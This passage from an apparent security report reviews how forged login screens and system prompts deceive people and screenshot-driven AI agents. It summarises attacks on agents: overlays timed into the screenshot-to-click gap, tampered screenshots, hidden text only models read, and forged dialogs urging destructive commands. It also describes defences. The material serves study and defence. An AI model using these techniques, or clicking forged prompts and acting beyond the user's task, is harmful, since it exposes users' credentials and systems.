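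A later experiment on phones was more encouraging. Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015), in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, had 221 people use an app for a fictional bank over one week. Three groups chose a personal image for the login screen. On the last day, the app showed them a forged login with no image, a wrong image from their own photo gallery, or a maintenance notice. A control group never had an image.

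Everyone in the control group entered their password, while some participants in the other groups detected the attack. The difference was statistically significant. The control group's forged screen matched the real one, but the other groups could use the image to tell the two apart.

These participants had read instructions about the image only a week earlier, and nearly all were 30 or younger. The experiment can't show whether people would still check the image after a year. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* found that habituation, pay and reminders about security did not change how well such images worked, at least in the forms it tested.

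### Why absence is harder to notice

A missing image does nothing to attract attention, unlike a warning, which appears when the user needs it. The user has to remember what should be there while trying to do something else. A fake login screen that never asks for Ctrl+Alt+Del exploits the same weakness.

Users can also explain away a missing image. *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007), a commentary on the bank experiment, attributes this to inconsistent websites. PayPal, for example, had several login pages, so customers who saw no image could assume that the page they were on did not use one. In the bank experiment, 27 of 57 people stopped at the warning page, but only 2 of 60 stopped when the image was missing. This fits the explanation, but the warning always came last, so earlier changes might already have made people suspicious.

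Repeated prompts make people pay less attention even to signs that are present. If clicking "Yes" always lets people continue and nothing bad follows, they learn that reading the prompt wastes time. In a pilot test, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues accidentally left the "Yes" button active before participants had typed anything, and many clicked it without entering a password.

Dark Reading's *Phony Pop-Up Warning Messages Dupe Most Users* describes an experiment with over 40 undergraduates who thought they were rating health websites for clutter. They saw one genuine Windows error message and three fakes. The fakes had visible faults, such as a flashing background or a browser status bar, but most students clicked "OK" on real and fake messages alike. People also mishandle genuine User Account Control (UAC) prompts. In a study of 45 people using Windows Vista and 7, 69% did not use and respond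 to them correctly.

### Four months with an attention sequence

The most direct test of a secure attention sequence is *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* (Libonati, McCune and Reiter, 2011). It studies Bumpy, which lets people type secrets on a computer they do not trust. A small protected module receives each key press before the operating system does. When the user types "@@", the module encrypts what follows for the website and passes only asterisks to the computer. A separate device, the trusted monitor, beeps and displays the name of the website that will receive the secret.

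For about four months, 85 students logged in to a course website using either an ordinary password or a simulation of one of four designs:

- **Original:** the user types "@@" and checks the monitor.
- **Graphical:** the user double-clicks the password box, which turns green, and checks the monitor.
- **Site sequence:** the user chooses a sequence for each website, such as "@ama@" for Amazon, and there is no monitor.
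- **Challenge:** the user types "@@" and then a two-digit number from the monitor. If the number is missing, the module discards the password.

After six weeks without attacks, the website began to simulate them on about half of its login pages. In some attacks, the protection appeared to fail or the monitor displayed the wrong website's name. In others, the password box already contained the attention sequence, which tempted users to skip typing it. In the last phase, the site explained each mistake after the user had logged in.

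For each login *l*, the researchers calculated the share of the password that malware would have obtained:

*L*(*l*) = characters leaked ÷ length of the password

They then took each user's average *L* and highest *L*. The average estimates what an attacker gets from one login, and the highest estimates what an attacker gets by watching for weeks. The table gives the mean of these values across users. "Recording only" means that the malware recorded typing without trying to mislead the user.

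| Design | Recording only, average | Active attack, average | Active attack, highest | Active attack after warnings, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 18% | 33% | 12% |
| Graphical | 3% | 41% | 77% | 18% |
| Site sequence | 12% | 43% | 71% | 29% |
| Challenge | 6% | 25% | 44% | 4% |

The low figures in the first column show that students usually remembered to protect their passwords, but their occasional lapses added up. With the original design, recording malware obtained an average of 4% of the password per login and 28% over the 26 days of the first attack phase.

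When the sequence was already in the box, users of the site-sequence design leaked 53% of their password on average, compared with 5% for the original design and 6% for the challenge design. Libonati and colleagues attribute the difference to the monitor. Its users expected a response before typing their password, so the lack of one interrupted their routine.

The study's conditions favoured the designs. The students had heard about the attacks in advance and could win up to $150, with deductions for leaked passwords. They could escape an attack by reloading the page, and 51 of the 136 students in the course chose not to take part. The monitor was a window on the web page rather than a separate device. The study is good evidence that people can learn an attention sequence, but ordinary users without these incentives would probably do worse.

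### Which changes helped

Explaining mistakes to users reduced the average leak from active attacks in all four designs, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the graphical one. Some users did worse after the warnings. Libonati and colleagues suggest making people repeat a login right after a mistake, but caution that attackers could imitate the training messages to give false instructions.

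Making users copy a number from the monitor also appears to help. After the warnings, the challenge design had the lowest average leak from active attacks, significantly lower than that of the site-sequence design. However, a login took about 11.5 seconds, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary password. Copying the number also did not guarantee that people read the website's name beside it. Before the warnings, users of this design still leaked an average of 43% of their password when the monitor showed the wrong site's name.

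Bravo-Lillo and colleagues propose combining an attention sequence with a secret picture, but did not test the combination. The user presses the key sequence and then expects to see the picture before typing a password. If a prompt appears without the picture, the user can press the key sequence to check the prompt.

### Are users the weak point?

The experiments give some support to the common view that the human is "the weakest link in computer security" (Juang and Greenstein, 2011, *Evaluating the Usability and Security of Input Masking Techniques*). Over half of the bank customers continued past a full-page warning, and some students kept leaking their passwords after the website had explained their mistakes.

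But legitimate software had taught people many of the habits that the attacks exploited. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that Windows does not explicitly tell users always to press Ctrl+Alt+Del before entering their password, and that ordinary applications often ask for the password without requiring that step. They argue that operating systems must forbid programs from collecting login passwords through windows that can be forged. A malicious program could still draw a password box, but users would have a rule without exceptions for rejecting it.

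An attacker can choose when to strike and may need only one lapse, so a design that requires users to be vigilant at every prompt is incomplete. Passkeys reduce the problem by leaving no password for a false website to collect. Users still need some vigilance when they have to judge the request itself, such as the amount of a payment.

### How to test a new design

Participants need time to get used to a trusted path before researchers attack it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that even short field studies cannot prove such a design safe, because people form security habits over long periods of real use. A test before release can still expose serious weaknesses. It should include a genuine prompt for comparison and several kinds of attack:

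1. A close copy of the prompt that never asks for the attention sequence.
2. A copy without the expected picture, label or other sign.
3. A copy that explains the missing sign, for instance with a maintenance notice.
4. A copy with the wrong sign, such as another picture from the user's gallery.
5. A false screen that reacts to part of the sequence or pretends that the user has already entered it.
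6. A genuine-looking prompt with an unreasonable request.

For the last of these, *ConGISATA* (2026) provides a method that works during everyday phone use. Its software waited until participants were using their phones, then displayed requests in Android's own style, such as one for the calculator to access the camera. This tests whether people think about what they are approving, but not whether they can tell which program drew the dialog.

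Assigning the attacks at random avoids the problem in the bank experiment, where everyone saw the changes in the same order. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) used random assignment in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, which tested a mock voter-registration kiosk in a Boston park. An honest kiosk prints a code before the voter chooses an envelope. The researchers gave some participants a dishonest kiosk that issued only fake voting credentials, without telling them, and recorded whether they reported it. Reports should be counted separately because one person's report can protect others.

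Tests need to observe whether people follow the procedure correctly, as well as ask whether they understand it. Votes cast with fake credentials do not count. Of the 120 participants who learned about these credentials, 96% understood their use, but 10% mistakenly voted with one.

For each attack, researchers should report the share of participants who gave away the secret at least once as the main figure. Alongside it, they should report the share who completed the genuine procedure correctly, since a design that makes people refuse everything is useless. They should also report how many people dropped out and how many refused because they recognised the attack.

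A failure rate per prompt can look reassuringly low. If a user has a chance *p* of failing at each forged prompt, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* such prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, this is 63%. In practice, some people make many more mistakes than others, so measuring repeated failures directly is better.

If 14% of all users would fall for an attack, a test with 20 people would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no failures. Fewer than 20 people tested each version of Bumpy, so even finding no failures would not have shown that the design was safe.

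## What an agent that sees only screenshots lacks

People can learn to press the secure attention sequence before typing a password, and to stop if an expected sign is missing. A computer-use agent that works from screenshots usually can't do either. Any application may have drawn what the agent sees, and the agent's input comes from software, which operating systems try to prevent from triggering the sequence.

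### The output half: one image for every program

The display server keeps track of which program owns each window, but a screenshot of the combined image doesn't include this information. From the screenshot alone, even a perfect model could not distinguish an exact copy of a system dialog from the original.

A person shown only a still picture faces the same limit, but people using a computer usually have other evidence. They can notice that a playing video froze when the screen darkened, or press a key and watch how the window changes. An agent that sees one screenshot every few seconds misses most of this.

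Some agents also read a structured list of the buttons and text on the screen, which the operating system provides for accessibility tools. This doesn't solve the problem, because applications supply the labels in the list, so a forged dialog can include the right ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source Android agents, one of which reads such a list. They concluded that Android gives these agents no trusted indicator for distinguishing a system dialog from an app's imitation.

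A malicious app can also alter the screenshot before it reaches the model. The five agents ran on a PC that controlled the phone. Four of them saved each screenshot in phone storage that other apps could access, then copied it to the PC 50 to 500 milliseconds later. During that delay, a malicious app with permission to use the storage altered the image in at least 19 of 20 trials with each of the four. The fifth agent, MobA, avoided this attack by sending the image directly to the PC.

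An agent given an altered screenshot is like a person whose monitor an attacker has tampered with. The trusted computing base for the agent's view of the screen therefore includes the screenshot function, any storage the image passes through and the program that sends it to the model.

### What the agent sees and the user does not

A person watching an agent work may not see everything the agent sees. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, built misleading content into 13 Android apps. Some of it was text whose colour differed from the background by only 12 steps on a scale of 256. They also placed content beneath the phone's camera cutout, which hides it from the user but not from a screenshot. For agents that read accessibility labels, they altered the labels.

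The content was fixed before the tests, so it could not adapt to a user's request. In running apps, it led the agents to choose a decoy button in 67.2% of cases on average. In a separate study, none of the 195 participants noticed the faint text without prompting. The decoys were harmless, so the experiment measures how often an app's developer could redirect an agent, but not how much damage would follow.

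Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that six models could read overlay text at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials. They did not test whether the models would obey the text.

These results are a reason to rely less on a common safeguard, having a person watch the screen and interrupt the agent if something looks wrong. The person could see an ordinary page while the agent reads a false notice that an account is locked.

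### The input half: clicks without a person

An operating system can either refuse an agent's clicks because they are synthetic, as the Windows credential dialogs now do with clicks from ordinary programs, or accept them as the user's own.

Refusal protects the prompt but stops the agent's task until a person steps in. This pressures administrators to give the agent more privileges, as some UiPath customers considered doing for their software robots.

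Most windows accept the agent's clicks. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) points out that the agent then acts with the user's privileges, and that nothing marks its actions as the agent's. The paper calls this a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it. A web page, for example, has no right to delete the user's files, but an agent that believes a false message on the page might delete them. The computer's records would show only that the user's account deleted the files.

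The input half of a trusted path must also keep the user's answers secret, which some agents fail to do. Three of the five Android agents typed text using a system broadcast that any installed app could receive without special permission. One sent all its text this way, and the other two did so only for characters that Android's usual typing command could not handle, such as Chinese ones. In a test with such characters, a malicious app captured the text in 20 of 20 trials with each of the three agents. The app could read what the agent typed into a genuine screen, so recognising forgeries would not have helped.

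### Opening the channel

An ordinary agent on Windows lacks the privileges to trigger Ctrl+Alt+Del, and having them would not help it much. Windows would switch to Winlogon's desktop, where the agent cannot take screenshots or click, and the agent could not continue until a person returned to the ordinary desktop. The sequence opens a channel between Windows and whoever is looking at the monitor and using the keyboard.

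Android agents have something closer to an attention key because they can send the phone's home command. The command exits an app's false screen, much as pressing the home button exposed false password pop-ups on iPhones. But the agent must then judge the next screen from another screenshot. In the login test by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, the false screen appeared as soon as the real app opened, so returning to the app would probably have triggered the false screen again.

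### An elevation prompt in four cases

The UAC consent prompt, which Windows uses to confirm requests for administrator rights, shows how these limits combine. Suppose an agent runs as an ordinary program in an administrator's account and uses the usual Windows functions to take screenshots and send clicks. A prompt may come from Windows or from a malicious program, and the secure desktop, which hides genuine prompts from ordinary programs, may be on or off.

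| Prompt | Secure desktop | What the screenshot contains | What a click on "Yes" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | On | No prompt; the capture may fail or return a blank or old image | Never reaches the prompt |
| Forged | On | The forged prompt | Goes to the program that drew it |
| Genuine | Off | The genuine prompt, unless an overlay covers it | Has no effect, because UIPI blocks it |
| Forged | Off | The forged prompt | Goes to the program that drew it |

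When the prompt is genuine and the secure desktop is on, only a person can answer. The agent may not know why its task has stopped, and if it restarts the program, it may trigger a second prompt.

An agent's click on a forged "Yes" button, like a person's, does not elevate any program. The click is also of little use to malware already running in the user's account, which can generate clicks itself. It is more useful to a web page, because the browser may count it as user activation. The greater danger is a forged prompt that asks for a password the user has given the agent.

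When the secure desktop is off, the agent can see the genuine prompt, but UIPI silently blocks its clicks, so the button seems not to work. If the agent has UIAccess or administrator rights, the click succeeds and the agent approves the elevation without any human involvement. A malicious program that requested the elevation would then receive full administrator rights.

### Must a visible prompt be false?

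Judging by the table, when the secure desktop is on, any UAC prompt that an ordinary agent can see and click is a forgery. Windows shows the genuine prompt only on the secure desktop, which the agent cannot capture. People cannot use this rule, because they can see both genuine and forged prompts.

The rule works however good the forgery is. Malware can darken the background and copy every pixel of the prompt, but the copy is still on a desktop where the genuine prompt never appears. The rule also holds if software tampers with the screenshot, because any prompt it adds to the image is fake too.

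But the rule relies on assumptions about the agent and the computer:

- **The agent runs inside the Windows session as an ordinary program.** Many agents instead control a virtual machine from outside. The software that runs the virtual machine can capture its whole screen, including the secure desktop, and deliver clicks as if they came from hardware. Such an agent can see and approve a genuine prompt. A remote-control service with SYSTEM privileges may be able to do the same.
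- **The secure desktop really is on.** Users or administrators may have turned it off. The agent's controlling program should read the setting directly from Windows, because an application could forge a picture of the settings window.
- **The prompt is a UAC prompt.** Windows also shows some genuine credential dialogs on the ordinary desktop, so their visibility proves nothing.

The model also has to follow the rule when text on the screen contradicts it. A forged prompt could include a notice that an administrator had turned off the secure desktop for maintenance. A similar maintenance notice persuaded most bank customers to log in without their personal image.

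Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent can use the rule only to reject prompts. It never sees a prompt that it can safely accept, so a person still has to approve every genuine elevation.

### The visual confused deputy

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, give a name to a broader class of failures, in which an agent authorises an action because it is wrong about what is on the screen. In their definition, the model receives a screenshot *s*′ and chooses an action

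*a* = *f*(*s*′)

such as a click at certain coordinates. The agent is a visual confused deputy if

*e*_actual ≠ *e*_perceived

where *e*_perceived is the element the model intended to click and *e*_actual is the element at those coordinates on the real display. The operating system cannot detect the mistake from the command, because a pair of coordinates does not reveal what the model believed was there.

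Liu and colleagues identify three causes. The model may misjudge where a button is, even without an attacker. Malicious software may alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click.

One demonstration of an altered screenshot used a mock dashboard for a company's security staff, with a harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button and a restricted button for resetting credentials. A compromised part of the agent's own software swapped the images of the two buttons in the screenshot. A model trying to click the harmless button would choose the coordinates of the restricted one, and a click there opened the credential reset dialog. An investigator could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary misplaced click.

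A forged login screen fits this definition only if an element's identity includes the program that owns it. The agent clicks the button it meant to click, at the right coordinates, but is wrong about which program will receive the click. A model that locates buttons more accurately will make fewer misplaced clicks, but it still cannot identify the program that owns a window if the image does not contain that information.

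Liu and colleagues argue that better models will not eliminate the visual confused deputy. Their evidence on misplaced clicks comes from 2024 and 2025 models, so we can infer little from it about current ones. But the argument is sound for altered screenshots and for screens that change after the screenshot is taken, since neither problem depends on how well the model interprets the image it receives.

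### The gap between screenshot and click

An agent chooses its click from a screenshot that is already out of date. If it captures the screen at time *T*_obs and clicks at time *T*_act, the gap is

Δ = *T*_act − *T*_obs

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured how long Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 took between checking the screen and acting, on ten tasks in a Linux virtual machine. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the agent checks one state of the screen and acts on another.

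Xu then simulated a malicious program that ran on the same desktop without administrator rights. One second after the screenshot, the program changed what was on the screen where the agent intended to click. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

| What appeared after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covering the whole screen | 67% | 100% | 100% |
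| A small window over a "Place Order" button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| A transparent layer inside the web page | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Xu placed the window where Claude usually clicked, and the other two models tended to aim slightly lower, so the differences in the second row do not show that Qwen3.6-plus resisted the attack. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window to match. The transparent layer left the page looking exactly the same, so even a second screenshot just before the click would not have revealed it.

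Less precise attacks captured none of Claude's clicks. A banner in the corner of the screen failed because it didn't cover the target. A warning dialog in the middle of the screen also failed, though it often stopped the agent from finishing its task.

Xu's program also could not cover the dock, the bar of application icons on the GNOME desktop. The compositor draws the dock itself and keeps it above ordinary windows. A system prompt with the same protection would be safe from a late overlay, but an application could still imitate the prompt elsewhere on the screen.

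The gap can also cause harm when the button has not moved. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents, describes pages whose data change after the agent has checked them. An agent with a spending limit may read an acceptable price and press "Buy" after the price has risen. The paper also covers actions that are valid only briefly, such as entering a one-time code, which may expire while the model is still working.

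Faster models will shorten the gap but are unlikely to close it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest models generate output up to 30% faster than their predecessors. But a program can open a window in tens of milliseconds, so even a gap one-tenth as long as Xu's average would leave it plenty of time.

### How often forged dialogs deceive agents

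In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to two standard test environments, one for desktop tasks and one for web tasks. The agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their success at their tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not prevent the attack. People would usually have recognised and ignored these pop-ups.

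The clearest test of login spoofing against agents is by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, who told each of five Android agents to log in to the messaging app WeChat. When WeChat opened, a malicious app covered it with a false login screen. Every agent tried to enter the credentials there in all 20 of its trials.

| Agent | Model in the test | Credentials entered in the false screen |
|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
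| AppAgentX | GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| MobA | GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | Qwen3-VL | 20 of 20 |
| Open-AutoGLM | AutoGLM-9B | 20 of 20 |

Three of the five agents used the same model, so the experiment tested only three models. None of the three is a current frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and AutoGLM-9B is a small model designed for phones. With only 20 trials, the true rate could also be somewhat below 100%, as in the small tests on people.

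The experiment also favoured the attacker. To detect when WeChat opened, the malicious app needed access to Android's accessibility service, which the user has to turn on. The agents were told to log in, so they expected a login screen. Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the attacks are feasible, not as estimates of how often they would succeed in everyday use.

Newer models might do better by checking which app is in the foreground or by refusing to type passwords at all, but examining a screenshot more closely would not help them detect a perfect copy.

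### Forged system dialogs and newer models

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including several from late 2025. Its desktop test inserted forged system dialogs into 209 recorded task sequences. The dialogs prompted the model to take actions outside the user's task, such as running a destructive database command. An attack counted as successful if the model chose coordinates inside the malicious button.

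The original instructions told the models to trust on-screen prompts and not to wait for a person to check them. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with neutral instructions, which told the models not to give dialogs priority over the user's task unless the task clearly required it. In a third version, they added a rule to refuse malicious or illegal activity. The table gives the attack's success rate on five of the models.

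| Model | Told to trust prompts | Neutral instructions | Added safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 67% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 65% | 20% |
| GLM-4.6V | 85% | 76% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14% | 36% | 9% |

Removing the advice to trust prompts helped most models only slightly, so the advice does not explain most of the failures. The safety rule helped much more. But the test included no genuine dialogs that the agent should accept, so it cannot show whether the models became better at recognising forgeries or just more reluctant to click any dialog.

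The rates also understate how often the dialogs influenced the models. In one case, a model wrote that it would click a false "Authorize" button but chose coordinates outside it. Wang and colleagues counted such cases in a second measure, which also includes agents that abandoned the user's task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop, this measure was 79%, compared with 43% for clicks that hit the button. The test did not execute the clicks, however, so it did not establish that any of them would have caused harm.

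A model can reject a request in one of these dialogs, such as one to wipe a database, because the user never asked for it, even if the model doesn't know who drew the dialog. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model judges requests sensibly. The model has no such clue when a forged login screen appears after the user has asked it to log in.

### Deceptive web pages

Ordinary websites also contain misleading elements, such as fake download links and advertisements that look like part of the page. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 200 web tasks with such elements.

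| Agent's model | Tasks in which deception succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 43.5% |

The two low deception rates are not good evidence of caution, because these agents failed at almost everything, and an agent that rarely clicks anything useful will also click fewer traps. The most capable of the three was also deceived most often. All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

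Zhang, Hua and colleagues also cite another 2026 study, in which deceptive designs misled agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time. The 70% figure differs greatly from their own, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the tasks and agents chosen. None of these figures can serve as a general rate for deceptive web pages.

### What the system cards measure

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The tests in them closest to this problem concern prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what an AI system does by placing text or images where the system will read them.

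According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. When attackers had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model can therefore be much easier to attack through a screen than through other channels.

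Later models did far better on the tests Anthropic chose. The Decoder, citing the company's system card, reports that no attack on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

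The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and the zero for Opus 5 come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure how much the models improved. The newer results are still good evidence that frontier models now resist many instructions hidden in web pages. The high rates for models from 2024 and 2025 probably overstate how easily such instructions would redirect a current model.

Results on prompt injection are much weaker evidence about forged dialogs. Attackers usually use prompt injection to make an agent depart from the user's task, and developers can train a model to notice the conflict. A forged login screen need not contain any instruction that conflicts with the task. If the user has asked the agent to log in, a well-behaved agent would type the password. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that research on agent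 security has paid less attention to images than to text and code.

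## Giving an agent a way to recognise the system's own windows

An agent that works from screenshots cannot detect a perfect forgery of a system window, so the operating system has to give it evidence that applications cannot produce. The evidence can be part of the image, such as a label on each window, or it can be sent to the agent separately.

| Method | What must work correctly | What an attacker can still do | Status |
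|---|---|---|---|
| Window label or reserved screen area | The display server, the screenshot's route to the model, and the model's attention | Draw a false label inside a window, or explain away a missing one | In use for people, proposed for agents |
| Secret mark | The same, plus every program that can capture the screen | Copy the mark from a screenshot | Tested on people, proposed for agents |
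| Signed interface elements | The system's signing key and the program that checks signatures | Reuse an old signed element, or cover part of a genuine one | Proposed |
| System dialogs sent as structured messages | The system service and the agent's controlling program | Put misleading text in a field that the requester fills in | Proposed, with a partial precedent in browsers |
| Window ownership, checked again at the click | The display server and the controlling program | Take over the right program, or mislead the agent inside its window | Partly built |

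### Labels in the screenshot

A display server could permanently label each window with its owner, as Qubes does, or show labels on request, as Nitpicker does. The labels would appear in an agent's screenshots, so existing agents could use them without a new interface.

A reserved area helps only if applications can never draw there. Phones don't guarantee this around the camera cutout. Li and colleagues showed this by placing text on both sides of it, where people expect status messages. In their example of a cloud storage app, they wrote on the left that sharing was locked until the user verified the account, and on the right they put an instruction to tap "OK", a decoy button between the two pieces of text. A model could easily mistake this for a message from Android. To prevent that, the system would have to keep its strip visible even when an app fills the screen.

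As in EROS, an application could draw a false window inside its own window, so the agent would have to trust only the outermost border. An attacker might also draw a false label that only the agent can read. Zhang, Xie and colleagues hid an app's icon in slight colour differences within an image that looked plain white to people, and the AI models they tested could identify it.

Even a label that nobody can forge is useless if the model ignores it. Most bank customers ignored a missing personal image, and agents in 2024 ignored instructions about pop-ups, but neither result shows how a current model would treat a genuine system label.

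The controlling program could check the label itself. Before every click, ordinary code can compare the pixels in a fixed strip with the expected ones, and text on the screen cannot make it skip the check. But if this program does the checking, it would be simpler for the display server to send it the owner's name as data than for the program to recover the name from an image.

### Secret marks

A secret picture shared by the system and the agent works only if no application can copy it. This is hard to ensure with an agent, because every screenshot of a genuine prompt contains the secret.

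Two of the Android agents that Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested saved screenshots where other apps could read them and also kept copies in logs for replaying tasks. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on human approval of agents' actions, points out that accessibility services on a phone can read the content of any app's window. A malicious web page might also include a request for the agent to describe the picture.

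A mark that changed with every prompt would be worthless to anyone who copied it. The display server could compute it as

*m* = MAC_*k*(*n*, *p*)

where *n* is a fresh number, *p* is the content of the prompt, and *k* is a key shared with the controlling program. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can compute without the key. A mark copied onto a different prompt would fail the check. But a model cannot verify such a code by looking at it, so the controlling program would have to do this and would need the prompt's content as data.

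### Signed elements and structured messages

Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that platforms could cryptographically sign interface elements or use a trusted execution environment for security-critical dialogs. They do not specify what the signature should cover. A signature over the pixels would become invalid whenever software resized or compressed the screenshot. Signing the dialog's text instead would avoid this, but an attacker could replay an old signed dialog. The signed data would therefore need to include the time, the dialog's position and the request it belongs to. The display server would still have to confirm that no overlay covered the dialog.

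Keeping system dialogs out of screenshots would be simpler. The operating system could instead send the controlling program a message with the requesting program's name, the permission requested and a number identifying the request. Any system dialog that appeared in a screenshot would then be fake. This extends the rule that an ordinary agent should never see a genuine UAC prompt, but the agent would also learn why its task had stopped.

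Browser automation already works this way for one kind of dialog. Chrome's debugging interface reports a web page's alert boxes to the controlling program as events that include the type of box, its text and the page's address.

The message must also remain distinguishable from text on the screen. Shahriar and colleagues observe that screenshots, files and tool output enter a model's context "with no record of origin". If the controlling program added system messages to that context, a web page could imitate their format. The program should instead respond to the message directly, for example by pausing the agent, before the model reads any of it. Some fields in the message may also contain text written by the requester, just as iOS permission alerts include explanations written by developers.

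### Checking who owns the window when the click lands

The display server could also send each screenshot with a list of all windows, their owners and their positions. This would protect system dialogs as well as ordinary programs that ask for passwords. Microsoft Windows already lets a program look up which process owns the window at a given point. Under Wayland, only the compositor has this information, so it would need a new interface to share it with agents.

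Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend a version that Android agents could adopt now. The agent would keep a list of the apps it expects to use, and check which app is in the foreground before and after each action. This check should have exposed the false WeChat login screen in their experiment, because the screen belonged to another app, but they did not report testing it. It would not detect an overlay, because Android does not count an overlay as the foreground app.

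The owner can change in the seconds between the screenshot and the click, so the check has to be repeated at the click. Xu built a related defence that compares images. Just before each click, it takes a new screenshot and cancels the action if it finds any of these changes:

- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target looks noticeably different.
- More than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed.
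- A new window has a word such as "security" or "warning" in its title.

In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, this stopped every attack that used an overlay or swapped one window for another. It added less than 0.1 seconds per action and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but those trials ran on a quiet desktop, and a playing video could easily exceed the 0.2% limit.

The defence stopped almost none of the attacks that placed a transparent layer inside a web page. The search for new windows also missed a window that the attacker had created earlier and kept hidden. Looking up the owner of the window at the clicked point would avoid this second problem. It would also detect a forgery already present in the first screenshot, which comparing two screenshots cannot do.

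*Atomicity for Agents* describes a similar check inside the browser. The check records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is planning, and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap an attacker can exploit from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

The same paper tested ten open-source agents and found that those that clicked by coordinates were vulnerable when the layout changed, while those that named a page element often were not. If the element had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. Agents could name windows in the same way. If the display server then checked the window and delivered the click in a single step, an attacker would have no time to change the layout between the check and the click.

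### Hiding untrusted content from the planner

Window ownership cannot separate a browser's own buttons from the web page in the same window. SA-CUA, which Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, introduced in October 2026, draws this finer boundary. It divides the agent's work between two models:

1. SA-CUA blacks out the contents of every window, then uncovers only the parts that its rules identify as trusted. The rules refer to the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and text that some agents also read. An AI model writes them in advance for each type of page or application, mostly without reading the page's text.
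2. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, receives this masked screenshot.
3. If the planner needs information from a masked part, it asks a second model, which sees the whole screen but cannot act. The answer must be of a fixed type, such as a date or an e-mail address, and the planner cannot read it yet.
4. SA-CUA checks the answer against a trusted source. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends "termcolor". A component that has not seen this name works out the expected answer independently, and the planner may use the name only if the two match.
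5. SA-CUA refuses clicks in masked areas, and typing when the selected field is masked.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design whose planner writes its whole plan without seeing the screen. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, SA-CUA | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, SA-CUA | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA |
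|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 in which the agent could ignore the attacker's text | 7.1% | 0% | 97.6% | 100% | 73.8% |
| 65 with the attack mixed into useful instructions | 38.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 81.5% | 27.7% |
| 78 in which the attacker replaced a value the agent needed | 38.5% | 0% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 29.5% |
| 36 desktop tasks without attacks | – | – | 58.3% | 38.9% | 8.3% |
| 99 website tasks without attacks | – | – | 91.9% | 49.5% | 19.2% |

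SA-CUA stopped every attack but completed far fewer of the ordinary tasks. Some of these tasks required acting on information that no trusted source could confirm, such as a seller's description of a laptop. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the masking covered all untrusted free text, but also 62% to 77% of the trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

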